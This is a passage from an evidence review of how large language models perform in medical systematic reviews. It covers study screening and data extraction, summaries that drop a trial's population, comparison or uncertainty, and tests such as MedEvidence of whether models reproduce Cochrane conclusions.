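| Screening: relevant studies kept | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original reviews' final decisions | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: irrelevant records rejected | The same | The same | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: correct items | 4,495 items from 7 reviews | Original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team compared risk-of-bias ratings with an adjudicated standard. On Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.95 with a tool for observational studies, far better than the custom ChatGPT. However, AC2 usually gives higher values than kappa when most studies get the same rating.

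The team then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original searches. After two people checked the results, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. So human omissions, or the age of a review, can also change what a summary should report.

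These results are strong evidence that LLMs can screen well, but weaker evidence that otto-SR beats good human reviewers. The people in the comparison missed 18% of relevant studies. Cao, in a conference abstract of the same title, describes their workflow as "dual", which should miss fewer studies than the 13% cited earlier for a single screener. The two figures come from tests on different reviews, so the comparison is rough, but these people may not have been especially good screeners, or their reviews may have been hard. The main tests also started with records that a search had already found, so they did not cover searching, the step at which general chatbots do worst. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, the team had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work.

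The May 2026 conference abstract says the Cochrane work took two days rather than about 12 work-years and calls the performance "superhuman". The preprint now says "high performance" instead.

A newer system, ReviewPilot, lets researchers set the criteria in conversation and records a reason for each exclusion. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it with three recent models on 5,614 records from expert reviews of four infectious diseases. Its best screening score was a macro F1 of 0.776. F1 combines recall with the share of kept records that are relevant. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for inclusions and exclusions, so it does not by itself measure how many relevant studies the system lost. For extraction, the best F1 was 0.788.

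ReviewPilot marks an extracted value as "verified" when the quotation cited for it appears in the paper, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the quotation may not support the value. They also disclose that they refined the screening method using scores from the same records they tested it on.

### How these papers word their claims

Researchers usually try several prompts before settling on one. If they choose the prompt that does best on the test records, the final score will be too high, because they have fitted the prompt to those records. This problem is common, and few papers give readers enough information to detect it. The basic protection is to lock the test set, setting it aside until the prompt is final.

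In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto, Cao and colleagues looked for such protections in 229 studies that tested LLMs on review tasks. The paper covers work up to December 2025. The studies contained 440 tests, and researchers reported locking the test set for only one of them, though some may have done so without mentioning it. Reporting was also poor on details needed to repeat the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for describing the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol, the plan that researchers write in advance.

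The studies' wording was more careful than their methods. Lai and colleagues counted 837 claims and 693 caveats, and judged two-thirds of the claims to be weakly worded. The most common claim, made for 64.8% of the tests, was that the LLM outperformed what it was compared with. For 47.5% of the tests, the researchers claimed the LLM was ready for practical use, nearly always with a qualification. A qualification such as "with human oversight" is sensible, but readers can't tell from it whether the score is inflated.

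*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 117 publications on automated extraction, most of them from before LLMs. It found that as LLMs came into use, papers became less likely to report numerical results such as recall, the figure readers need to judge omissions.

### What review organisations require

The main guidance is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), written by more than 30 authors from review organisations around the world. It first appeared as a single paper in September 2024. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the guidance became three papers in summer 2025, and that the group has since updated them twice and submitted them to a journal. The current version dates from April 2026.

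In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence adopted a joint position based on RAISE. The statement, by Flemyng and colleagues, permits AI as long as authors can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. A person must oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for the result.

Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. That includes decisions on which studies to include, data extraction, risk of bias, GRADE ratings, plain-language summaries and text that sums up the strength of the evidence. Help with spelling or grammar generally does not count. The declaration should give:

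- the tool, its version and the date of use
- what the authors used it for
- evidence that it works well enough for this particular review
- any financial or other interest the authors have in it
- its limitations and how they might affect the result

RAISE also sets out when to avoid a tool. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise authors to consider stopping if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, only the developer has made performance claims, or there is no way to audit the output. To explain why test data must be separate, they compare a student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper with one who scored 68% without it, and ask whose medical knowledge you would trust more.

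Under the guidance, authors should test a tool within their own review before relying on it for screening, extraction or quality assessment. When a tool is used to translate searches between databases or draft text, a person should check the output.

Neither RAISE nor the joint statement sets a minimum recall. Flemyng and Lenkewitz say reviewers have not agreed on what performance is good enough. Cochrane is preparing a study that will test AI tools in real reviews. Researchers published the study's protocol in April 2026. In its *Author Digest* of March 2026, Cochrane invited authors to help select the tools and announced that its conflict-of-interest form would cover interests in AI.

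## Summaries that drop a study's limits

A review team can find every trial and extract every number correctly but still publish a misleading summary by leaving out the limits on a finding. Those limits often take up only a few words, and removing them rarely makes a sentence false.

### Removing one limit at a time

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes the abstract of a trial that compared aspirin tablets with enoxaparin injections for preventing blood clots after joint surgery. A careful summary would be: "In one trial, patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis developed more symptomatic clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin." Each row below removes one limit from that sentence.

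| Limit removed | Shortened sentence | What a prescriber might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "In one trial, patients developed more symptomatic clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin." | Enoxaparin is also the better choice after a broken hip or during a long stay on a medical ward. |
| Past tense | "One trial shows that patients who have a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis develop more symptomatic clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin." | The next patient will do better on enoxaparin, even if surgical practice has changed since the trial. |
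| Comparison | "In one trial, patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis developed more symptomatic clots within 90 days on aspirin." | Aspirin causes clots, so patients should stop taking it. |
| Uncertainty | "Patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis developed more symptomatic clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin." | The question is settled, perhaps by several trials. |

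Dropping the comparison is the most dangerous of these cuts. A hurried reader of the third sentence could easily think that aspirin is worse than no treatment, which a comparison with enoxaparin can't show. Only the present-tense sentence could be false, because the result may not hold outside the trial.

Meta's LLaMA 3.3 wrote in its summary of the real abstract that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing these clots after hip or knee replacement. That sentence keeps the comparison and most of the description of the population, but it omits the 90-day timeframe and the restriction to patients with osteoarthritis. It also changes the result to the present tense.

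The same model's summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, omitted much more. The abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. It left out the body mass index result, which a doctor choosing a drug for an overweight teenager would want to know. The conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote does not mention safety.

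*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses this kind of rewriting as a test. Its instructions tell a model to rewrite a scientific sentence so that it claims more than the evidence supports, without changing any number, name or finding, so software that compares only facts would find little to flag.

### An early test on Cochrane abstracts

Researchers noticed the problem soon after ChatGPT came out. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT text from the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews, without the authors' conclusions, and asked for four-sentence summaries. In the best of three set-ups, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's summaries contained factual inconsistencies.

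Two of the errors they named concern lost limits. An "omitted attribute" is a missing detail, such as the type of dementia a review covered, which makes the conclusion too broad. A "certainty illusion" occurs when a summary overstates or understates the certainty of its source. One review had moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure on narrowed brain arteries raised the short-term risk of stroke and death, but the summary presented the evidence as low quality. Later studies directly tested for overconfidence about uncertain effects.

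Tang and colleagues' experts found no case in which a wrong or missing attribute could have harmed a patient, but they judged that omitting larger elements, such as an outcome, could cause harm. The study included too few summaries to rule out harm from wrong or missing attributes.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee's test was much larger. They chose four models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. The models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full articles all reported clinical studies.

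The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members the finding covers ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, such as "coffee does not increase" extra heartbeats where the abstract had "did not"
- a recommendation, such as advice to consider a Mediterranean diet where the abstract only called its results supportive of one

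A text counted as "generalised" if it contained at least one of these. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report high agreement, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

The researchers assessed only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether a broad conclusion was justified. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The difference, 45 percentage points, is the model's overall overgeneralisation score. This is a net figure, because 48 summaries broadened a restricted abstract and three narrowed a broad one.

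The table shows the percentage of summaries of medical abstracts that have a broad conclusion. Broad conclusions appear in 20% of the abstracts themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the request for accuracy on only some of the models.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
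| LLaMA 2 | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

The paper's headline result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures are the models' rates minus the abstracts' rate of 20%. DeepSeek had the lowest figure, with the plain request (46 minus 20), and LLaMA 3.3 had the highest, with the accuracy request (93 minus 20).

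Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the models, a request that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a broad conclusion by 90% (95% CI 11% to 226%). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with the same request. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only three prompts, and a more specific instruction, such as "keep the population, dose and comparison", might work better.

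Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to be worse, but the evidence for this is mixed. LLaMA's share rose from 51% to 89% between versions 2 and 3.3, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. But the even newer ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both, and the study tested no older version of DeepSeek. Training models on people's ratings of their answers might cause a decline, since raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, but the study did not test this.

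The paper recommends Claude for summarising research because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That is weak grounds for trusting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its share was 40%, twice that of the abstracts and only one summary fewer than ChatGPT-4.5's 41%. The paper treats ChatGPT-4.5's increase as significant (p = 0.047) and Claude's as not (p = 0.064), but neither meets the corrected threshold of 0.025 given in its methods.

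Another recommendation is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chatbot websites do not let users change this setting.

### What "five times more likely" means

Peters and Chin-Yee also had human summaries of the 100 clinical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise research for doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalised more often than the human ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% CI 3.06 to 7.70).

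The paper's abstract describes the LLM summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* both reported this as five times. But the figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

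Suppose the human summaries generalise in 20% of cases. Then:

- human odds = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- LLM odds = 0.25 × 4.85 ≈ 1.21
- LLM share = 1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.55

So the models would generalise in about 55% of summaries, or 2.7 times as often as people. The confidence interval gives a range of 43% to 66%. The conversion is approximate because the statistical model also allows for differences between articles.

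The gap between the two readings depends on how common the error is. At the same odds ratio, if people generalised in 1% of summaries, the models would do so in 4.7%, almost five times as often. If people generalised in half of their summaries, the models would do so in 83%, or 1.7 times as often.

The figures for abstracts are a real example of the same problem. The paper describes LLaMA 3.3 as 39 times more likely to generalise than the medical and scientific abstracts, and ChatGPT-4o as 9 times more likely. But in the counts for medical abstracts, the originals generalised 20% of the time, compared with 89% for LLaMA 3.3 (4.5 times as often) and 65% for ChatGPT-4o (3.3 times as often).

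The pooled figure of 4.85 also covers models with very different results. The odds ratio against the human summaries, converted from the paper's regression results, is about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 0.7, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee did not include Claude in this comparison.

### Missing age groups

Patients' ages are among the limits that matter most to a prescriber, since a dose that is safe for an adult may harm a child. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether models keep patients' ages when they write a review's abstract from the abstracts of its studies.

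They collected 44 systematic reviews, each about children, adults or older adults, with around 1,200 studies between them, and called the dataset DemogSummary. They then checked what share of the age terms in the published review was missing from the generated abstract. With an ordinary prompt, the average omission rates were:

| Reviews about | GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen 2.5 | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
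| Children | 16% | 2% | 9% |
| Adults | 19% | 22% | 50–55% |
| Older adults | 8% | 2% | 5% |

(Longformer's rate for adults is a range because the paper reports 50% omission but 45% retention, and the two should add up to 100%.)

Every model did worst on the reviews about adults. Perhaps writers treat adults as the default patient and models do the same, though Aghaebe and colleagues did not establish the cause. The differences between age groups could also be partly chance, since each group had only 14 or 15 reviews. The paper's significance tests compare the models within each age group, not the age groups with each other.

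Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably reduce omissions. For adults, GPT-4.1 nano's omission rate doubled from 19% to 38%. Qwen's fell from 22% to 7%, but Qwen also added more groups that the review did not mention. One generated abstract wrongly added prisoners to a review about helping young adults stop smoking.

These results provide little evidence about the best current models, because GPT-4.1 nano is a small, cheap model and Longformer dates from 2020. The score also measures only whether an age term appears, so a summary could score well even if it attributed a finding to the wrong group.

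### When broad wording is reasonable

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, questions whether Peters and Chin-Yee were counting errors. Grawitch argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that discussion sections routinely go further, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, their study measured how closely models stick to a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

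Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad statements can be justified and can make science easier to follow, but they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original. They also compared the 600 article summaries with the full articles instead of the abstracts, and the models still generalised more (odds ratio 6.72). So cautious wording in the abstracts can't explain the whole result.

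For a prescriber, a missing limit matters if it would change anybody's treatment. By that standard, Grawitch is right about many of the cases. The paper prints nine randomly selected examples, and in three of them (on weight-loss surgery, coffee and genital herpes) the summary changes little except the tense. The enoxaparin sentence is also a fair guide for a surgeon about to replace an arthritic hip.

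Other examples are much harder to defend. An abstract on women who had had diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns an association into a cause. The study classified this as a change from past to present tense, the same category it used for the sentence about coffee. Another abstract reported that surgeons could perform a procedure on leg veins safely and successfully, and DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "safe and effective".

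The share of summaries that could mislead a prescriber is probably well below the reported 26% to 73%, but nobody has recoded them to find out. The coding also misses some dangerous omissions. "Patients developed more symptomatic clots on aspirin" is in the past tense, describes the participants and recommends nothing, so it would count as properly restricted even though it doesn't say what aspirin was compared with.

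The effect of wording also depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Generic conclusions scored 0.36 points higher than the same findings in the past tense. Biomedical researchers rated the generic versions 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, so they seem to discount broad wording somewhat. ChatGPT-5 rated the generic versions 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher.

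When asked how to report a finding about a treatment, 64% of the people surveyed chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the shorter version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was easier for non-experts. The survey measured ratings and preferences, not treatment decisions.

Summaries that are easier to read can be less complete. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites a study in which people found GPT-written trial abstracts more readable than the originals, but the GPT versions followed CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, much less closely. Doctors may rely on such texts for current evidence. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter that uses an LLM to summarise trial abstracts for hospital and general physicians.

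A model can also accurately summarise an abstract that is itself too broad. In an article in Stuff (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee report that, of over 500 studies in leading medical journals, more than half generalised beyond the people studied, and that fewer than 10% of those broad claims came with a justification. A summary that repeated such a claim would not count as an overgeneralisation in their test.

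LLM-assisted writing may also be making source texts less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. This pattern is consistent with LLM editing but does not prove it, and medical abstracts may not show the same pattern.

### Evidence from newer models

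Researchers do not appear to have repeated the full 2025 test on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the test's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation "did not reliably appear". Grawitch acknowledges that a trial of one article is only an anecdote.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.71 for balanced reporting of good and bad findings, but 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, even though the prompts prohibited adding information. With one annotator and so few summaries, these scores are a rough guide at best.

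The best recent evidence comes from a related task. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of clinical guidelines, and asked them to back each claim with an exact quotation. Another LLM judged whether the quotations supported the claims. It also identified claims that covered more patients than the quotation did, strengthened a recommendation or presented an association as a cause.

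| Model | Claims with quotations | Too many patients | Too strong | Association made a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 9 (1.4%) | 40 (6.2%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 527 | 9 (1.7%) | 14 (2.7%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 9 (1.5%) | 33 (5.4%) | 2 (0.3%) |

These percentages are per claim, not per summary, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from 2025. Claude Opus 5 made 54 such errors in 222 answers, or about one for every four answers, and GPT-5.4 made about one for every nine. The models were also given guidelines, which state who should get a treatment and how strongly the panel recommends it, whereas an abstract may leave readers to infer both.

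The judge had only the quotations that a model had selected, so other passages in the guideline may support some of these claims. Zhang and colleagues searched the guidelines for support missing from the quotations only when a claim had added a detail, not when it was too broad or too strong.

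## Different conclusions from the same trials

A summary can include every relevant trial, copy every figure correctly and keep each study's limits, yet still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the trials badly. Reviewers combine trials partly by arithmetic and partly by judging how far to trust each study. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested this step on its own in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They gave LLMs the studies behind published Cochrane reviews and checked whether the models reached the reviewers' conclusions.

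### How MedEvidence works

Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used for that conclusion, writes a short rationale and picks one of five answers:

| Answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
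|---|---|
| Higher | The treatment raises the outcome, or may raise it. |
| Lower | The treatment reduces the outcome, or may reduce it. |
| No difference | There is no difference, or no significant one. |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but were too uncertain to judge the effect. |
| Insufficient data | No study looked at the question, or none had enough data to analyse. |

Three people with one to five years of graduate education wrote the questions, spending about 20 minutes on each one. They took a conclusion from a review's abstract, turned it into a question and looked up how much weight each study carried in the reviewers' pooled result. They kept the question only if at least 75% of that weight came from studies whose available text gave figures for both groups and for the difference between them. So in principle, the text available to the models contained most of the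 numbers needed to answer the questions.

MedEvidence excludes conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, because two answers would fit. It counts both "may reduce" and "reduces" as "lower", so it doesn't test whether a model keeps the word "may".

### What the models scored

DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% CI 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) had already reported both figures in a preprint with the same title, which covered 24 models. The conference version adds a 25th model and a small comparison with doctors. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 250 (156 correct answers for DeepSeek V3), so they seem to leave out 34 of the 284 questions.

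For the comparison, three clinicians from outside the project each answered 20 questions from the same texts, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 72%, and the best scored 75%. Twenty questions are too few to support Polzak and colleagues' conclusion that the models lag behind experts. A score of 75% on 20 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%, which includes DeepSeek V3's score. The clinicians, who were working quickly, also missed the reviewers' conclusion more than a quarter of the time.

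The researchers reran the test under other conditions. Random guessing would score about 20%.

| Condition | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| No studies provided | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Studies in random order | 57.2% | 54.8% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 57.5% | 61.9% |

Both models did much worse without the studies, so they were not simply remembering the reviews from training.

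None of the four models with extra training on medical text clearly beat the general model it came from, and most did worse. But all four often failed to give an answer in the required format, which counted as wrong, so their scores are weaker evidence against medical training than they seem. One of them, OpenBioLLM 8B, never gave a valid answer. Even DeepSeek V3 was marked wrong on a question about umbilical cord care after reasoning to the right answer, apparently because it put the answer in bold. Still, formatting doesn't explain most of the errors. Across the models, only about 58% of the valid answers were correct.

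### Three trials of chest compressions

One question was whether more people with cardiac arrest survive to leave hospital when an untrained bystander gives continuous chest compressions rather than compressions interrupted by rescue breaths. The review included three trials, and none found a significant difference. A model given all three answered "no difference" because survival rates were similar in each.

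The reviewers answered that survival was "higher" with continuous compressions. When they pooled the trials, the share of patients who survived was 21% higher than in the comparison group (risk ratio 1.21, 95% CI 1.01 to 1.46).

The model wrongly treated three non-significant results as evidence of no effect. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the difference. Chance is a less convincing explanation when several trials find differences in the same direction.

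Two invented trials show how this works. Each has a risk ratio of 1.21. Statisticians pool the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.19 here, because doubling and halving a risk are then equally far from no effect (a ratio of 1, or a logarithm of 0). Each trial has a standard error of 0.13, which measures how much the result could vary by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so for one trial alone:

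0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.13 = −0.065 to 0.445

Converted back into risk ratios, that is 0.94 to 1.56. The interval includes 1, so neither trial is significant.

To pool the trials, a reviewer weights each one by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The weights are equal here, so the average stays at 0.19. The standard error of the pooled result is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight:

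1 ÷ √(1/0.13² + 1/0.13²) = 0.13 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.092

0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.092 = 0.010 to 0.370

Expressed as risk ratios, the interval is 1.01 to 1.45. The estimate is unchanged, but the interval no longer includes 1, so the conclusion changes from "no difference" to "higher".

Pooling can also make a result less precise. One of the reviews in MedEvidence covers two large trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol. After two years, the risk ratio was 0.24 (95% CI 0.19 to 0.30) in one trial and 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) in the other. The reviewers used a method that allows for real differences between trials and got a pooled ratio of 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81). That interval is wider than either trial's because the vaccine worked in both trials but the size of its effect differed. A model could get the direction of the effect from the two abstracts, but it would need to do the calculation to get the pooled interval.

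The models in MedEvidence worked from text, without statistical software. Polzak and colleagues read a selection of DeepSeek V3's answers and found no clear attempt to pool results. A system that can run code could easily do the arithmetic if it extracted the right figures and chose a suitable method.

### When the sources do not match the review

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source study agreed with the review's conclusion, but 41% of the time when none did. The chest-compression question belongs to the second group because no single trial supports the reviewers' answer.

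The gap is partly circular because the researchers decided whether a study agreed with the review by asking DeepSeek V3 the question again with only that study as a source. "Every source agreed" means that the same model gave the right answer from each study alone. Two clinicians repeated this exercise on 50 questions each and agreed with the model's classification 74% of the time. Other models also did better as agreement rose, so the pattern is probably real, but the size of DeepSeek V3's gap is unreliable.

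Failing to pool explains only some of the errors. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single source, where there is nothing to pool. One of those questions asks whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue more than placebo does. In a trial of people with Parkinson's disease, fatigue scores fell significantly in the group on the drug and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 answered that fatigue was "lower" with the drug. The reviewers compared the two improvements with each other, which is the purpose of having a placebo group, and found no difference. No model answered the question correctly. The trial's abstract compared each group only with its starting point, so a faithful summary of the abstract would also mislead.

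### Uncertain evidence

Every model did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which was on average the hardest of the five possible answers. Even the better models rarely chose it, and they often confused it with "no difference". These are very different findings for a doctor, because "no difference" suggests that either treatment will do, while "uncertain effect" means that one could still be clearly better or worse.

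A covid-19 trial in schools shows the confusion. It compared daily testing with ten days of self-isolation for contacts of infected people. Given the full paper, DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a ratio of 0.96 (95% CI 0.75 to 1.22). That interval is compatible with anything from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. The reviewers called the effect uncertain for that reason, and because many schools had no test data for staff. DeepSeek V3 also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

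Models can also present an uncertain effect as established. Two trials looked at when to start HIV treatment in people with cryptococcal disease, a fungal infection. Starting early might raise the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction as the immune system recovers. One trial found a significantly higher risk and the other found no significant difference, but a model summarized the risk as "higher". The reviewers judged the effect uncertain because there were very few cases of the reaction, its diagnosis is subjective, and the people diagnosing it knew which treatment each patient had received.

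Polzak and colleagues tried to fix this with a more detailed prompt, instructing the models to act as Cochrane authors, describe each study's design and participants, and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

The prompt may not have been a fair test of whether instructions can help. Its grading scale ranks studies mainly by design, with randomised trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. It barely covers imprecision and inconsistency between studies, which are both GRADE criteria and common reasons for calling an effect uncertain.

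### What the reviewers had and the models lacked

MedEvidence covers a narrow selection of reviews and leaves out larger ones with dozens of trials to reconcile. The researchers started with 6,709 Cochrane publications and kept only reviews with at most 12 included references, all of which had an abstract in PubMed. They took 100 of the 821 reviews that remained.

The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 source articles and only the abstracts of the rest, whereas Cochrane reviewers normally work from full papers. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from information the models lacked, such as how a trial handled missing data. The 75% rule guarantees numbers, but not the details needed to judge risk of bias.

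When the researchers compared full texts with abstracts for the same questions, the best models usually did better with the full texts (DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points), while most of the weakest did worse. The weaker models seem to have struggled with long inputs, so access to more papers would not have helped every model.

### The order of conflicting documents

Shuffling the studies made little difference to accuracy in MedEvidence. Individual answers may still have changed, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out in the accuracy score.

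Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, counted the changes directly. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, answered every question under five conditions:

| Documents provided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct one only | 91.6% |
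| Incorrect one only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the most stable. It changed 11.4% of its answers, although its accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between the two orders, which could be chance.

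The models' confidence was a poor guide for users trying to spot wrong answers. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes if the correct document came first and no if it came second, with a calculated confidence of almost 100% both times.

These documents were general web pages, some of them plainly wrong, rather than trials with different results. The models were also small and could answer only yes or no, without reasoning first. The exact percentages may not apply to a leading model that summarises research papers. But software that retrieves studies has to put them in some order, and anyone testing such a system could easily reverse that order and see whether the conclusion changes.

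In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested models using 81 published meta-analyses and reported a related weakness. When they supplied factually incorrect evidence, none of the models rejected it, and all of them based false conclusions on it.

### GPT-5

The newest model with published MedEvidence results appears to be OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, released in August 2025, whose scores work out to about 55%. Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks, but unlike MedEvidence, those tests don't isolate how well a model combines trials.

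Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 on questions from more than 8,500 Cochrane abstracts, with yes, no and no evidence as the possible answers. Without any documents, GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. GPT-5 scored 79% on reviews with over 100 citations and 59% on those with fewer than ten. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the answer key. In a manual check of 100, 86 were fully consistent with the source, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may be errors in the key.

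GPT-5 did worst on questions where the right answer was "no evidence". Wang and Chen take this as a sign that it gives confident answers and understates uncertainty, but their figures don't quite fit that explanation. GPT-5 correctly identified 37% of the 1,054 "no evidence" questions, or about 390. When it answered "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time, so it must have given that answer about 1,300 times, which is too often, and mostly on the wrong questions.

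When Wang and Chen supplied the review's own abstract, GPT-5's accuracy rose to an estimated 93.2%. They retested only a sample of the questions it had got wrong and assumed its correct answers would stay correct. Supplying three other PubMed abstracts instead raised accuracy to only an estimated 75.2%. The 93.2% figure measures reading comprehension, since a Cochrane abstract includes the reviewers' conclusion.

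Both models did best on recommendations from American Heart Association guidelines, where accuracy was around 90% or higher. That task was to say whether evidence supports a recommendation, which is probably easier because most published recommendations have some support. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were concentrated among weak recommendations and those based on limited data or expert opinion. It scored only 56.3% on guidelines written as continuous text, often answering yes when the guideline reported no benefit.

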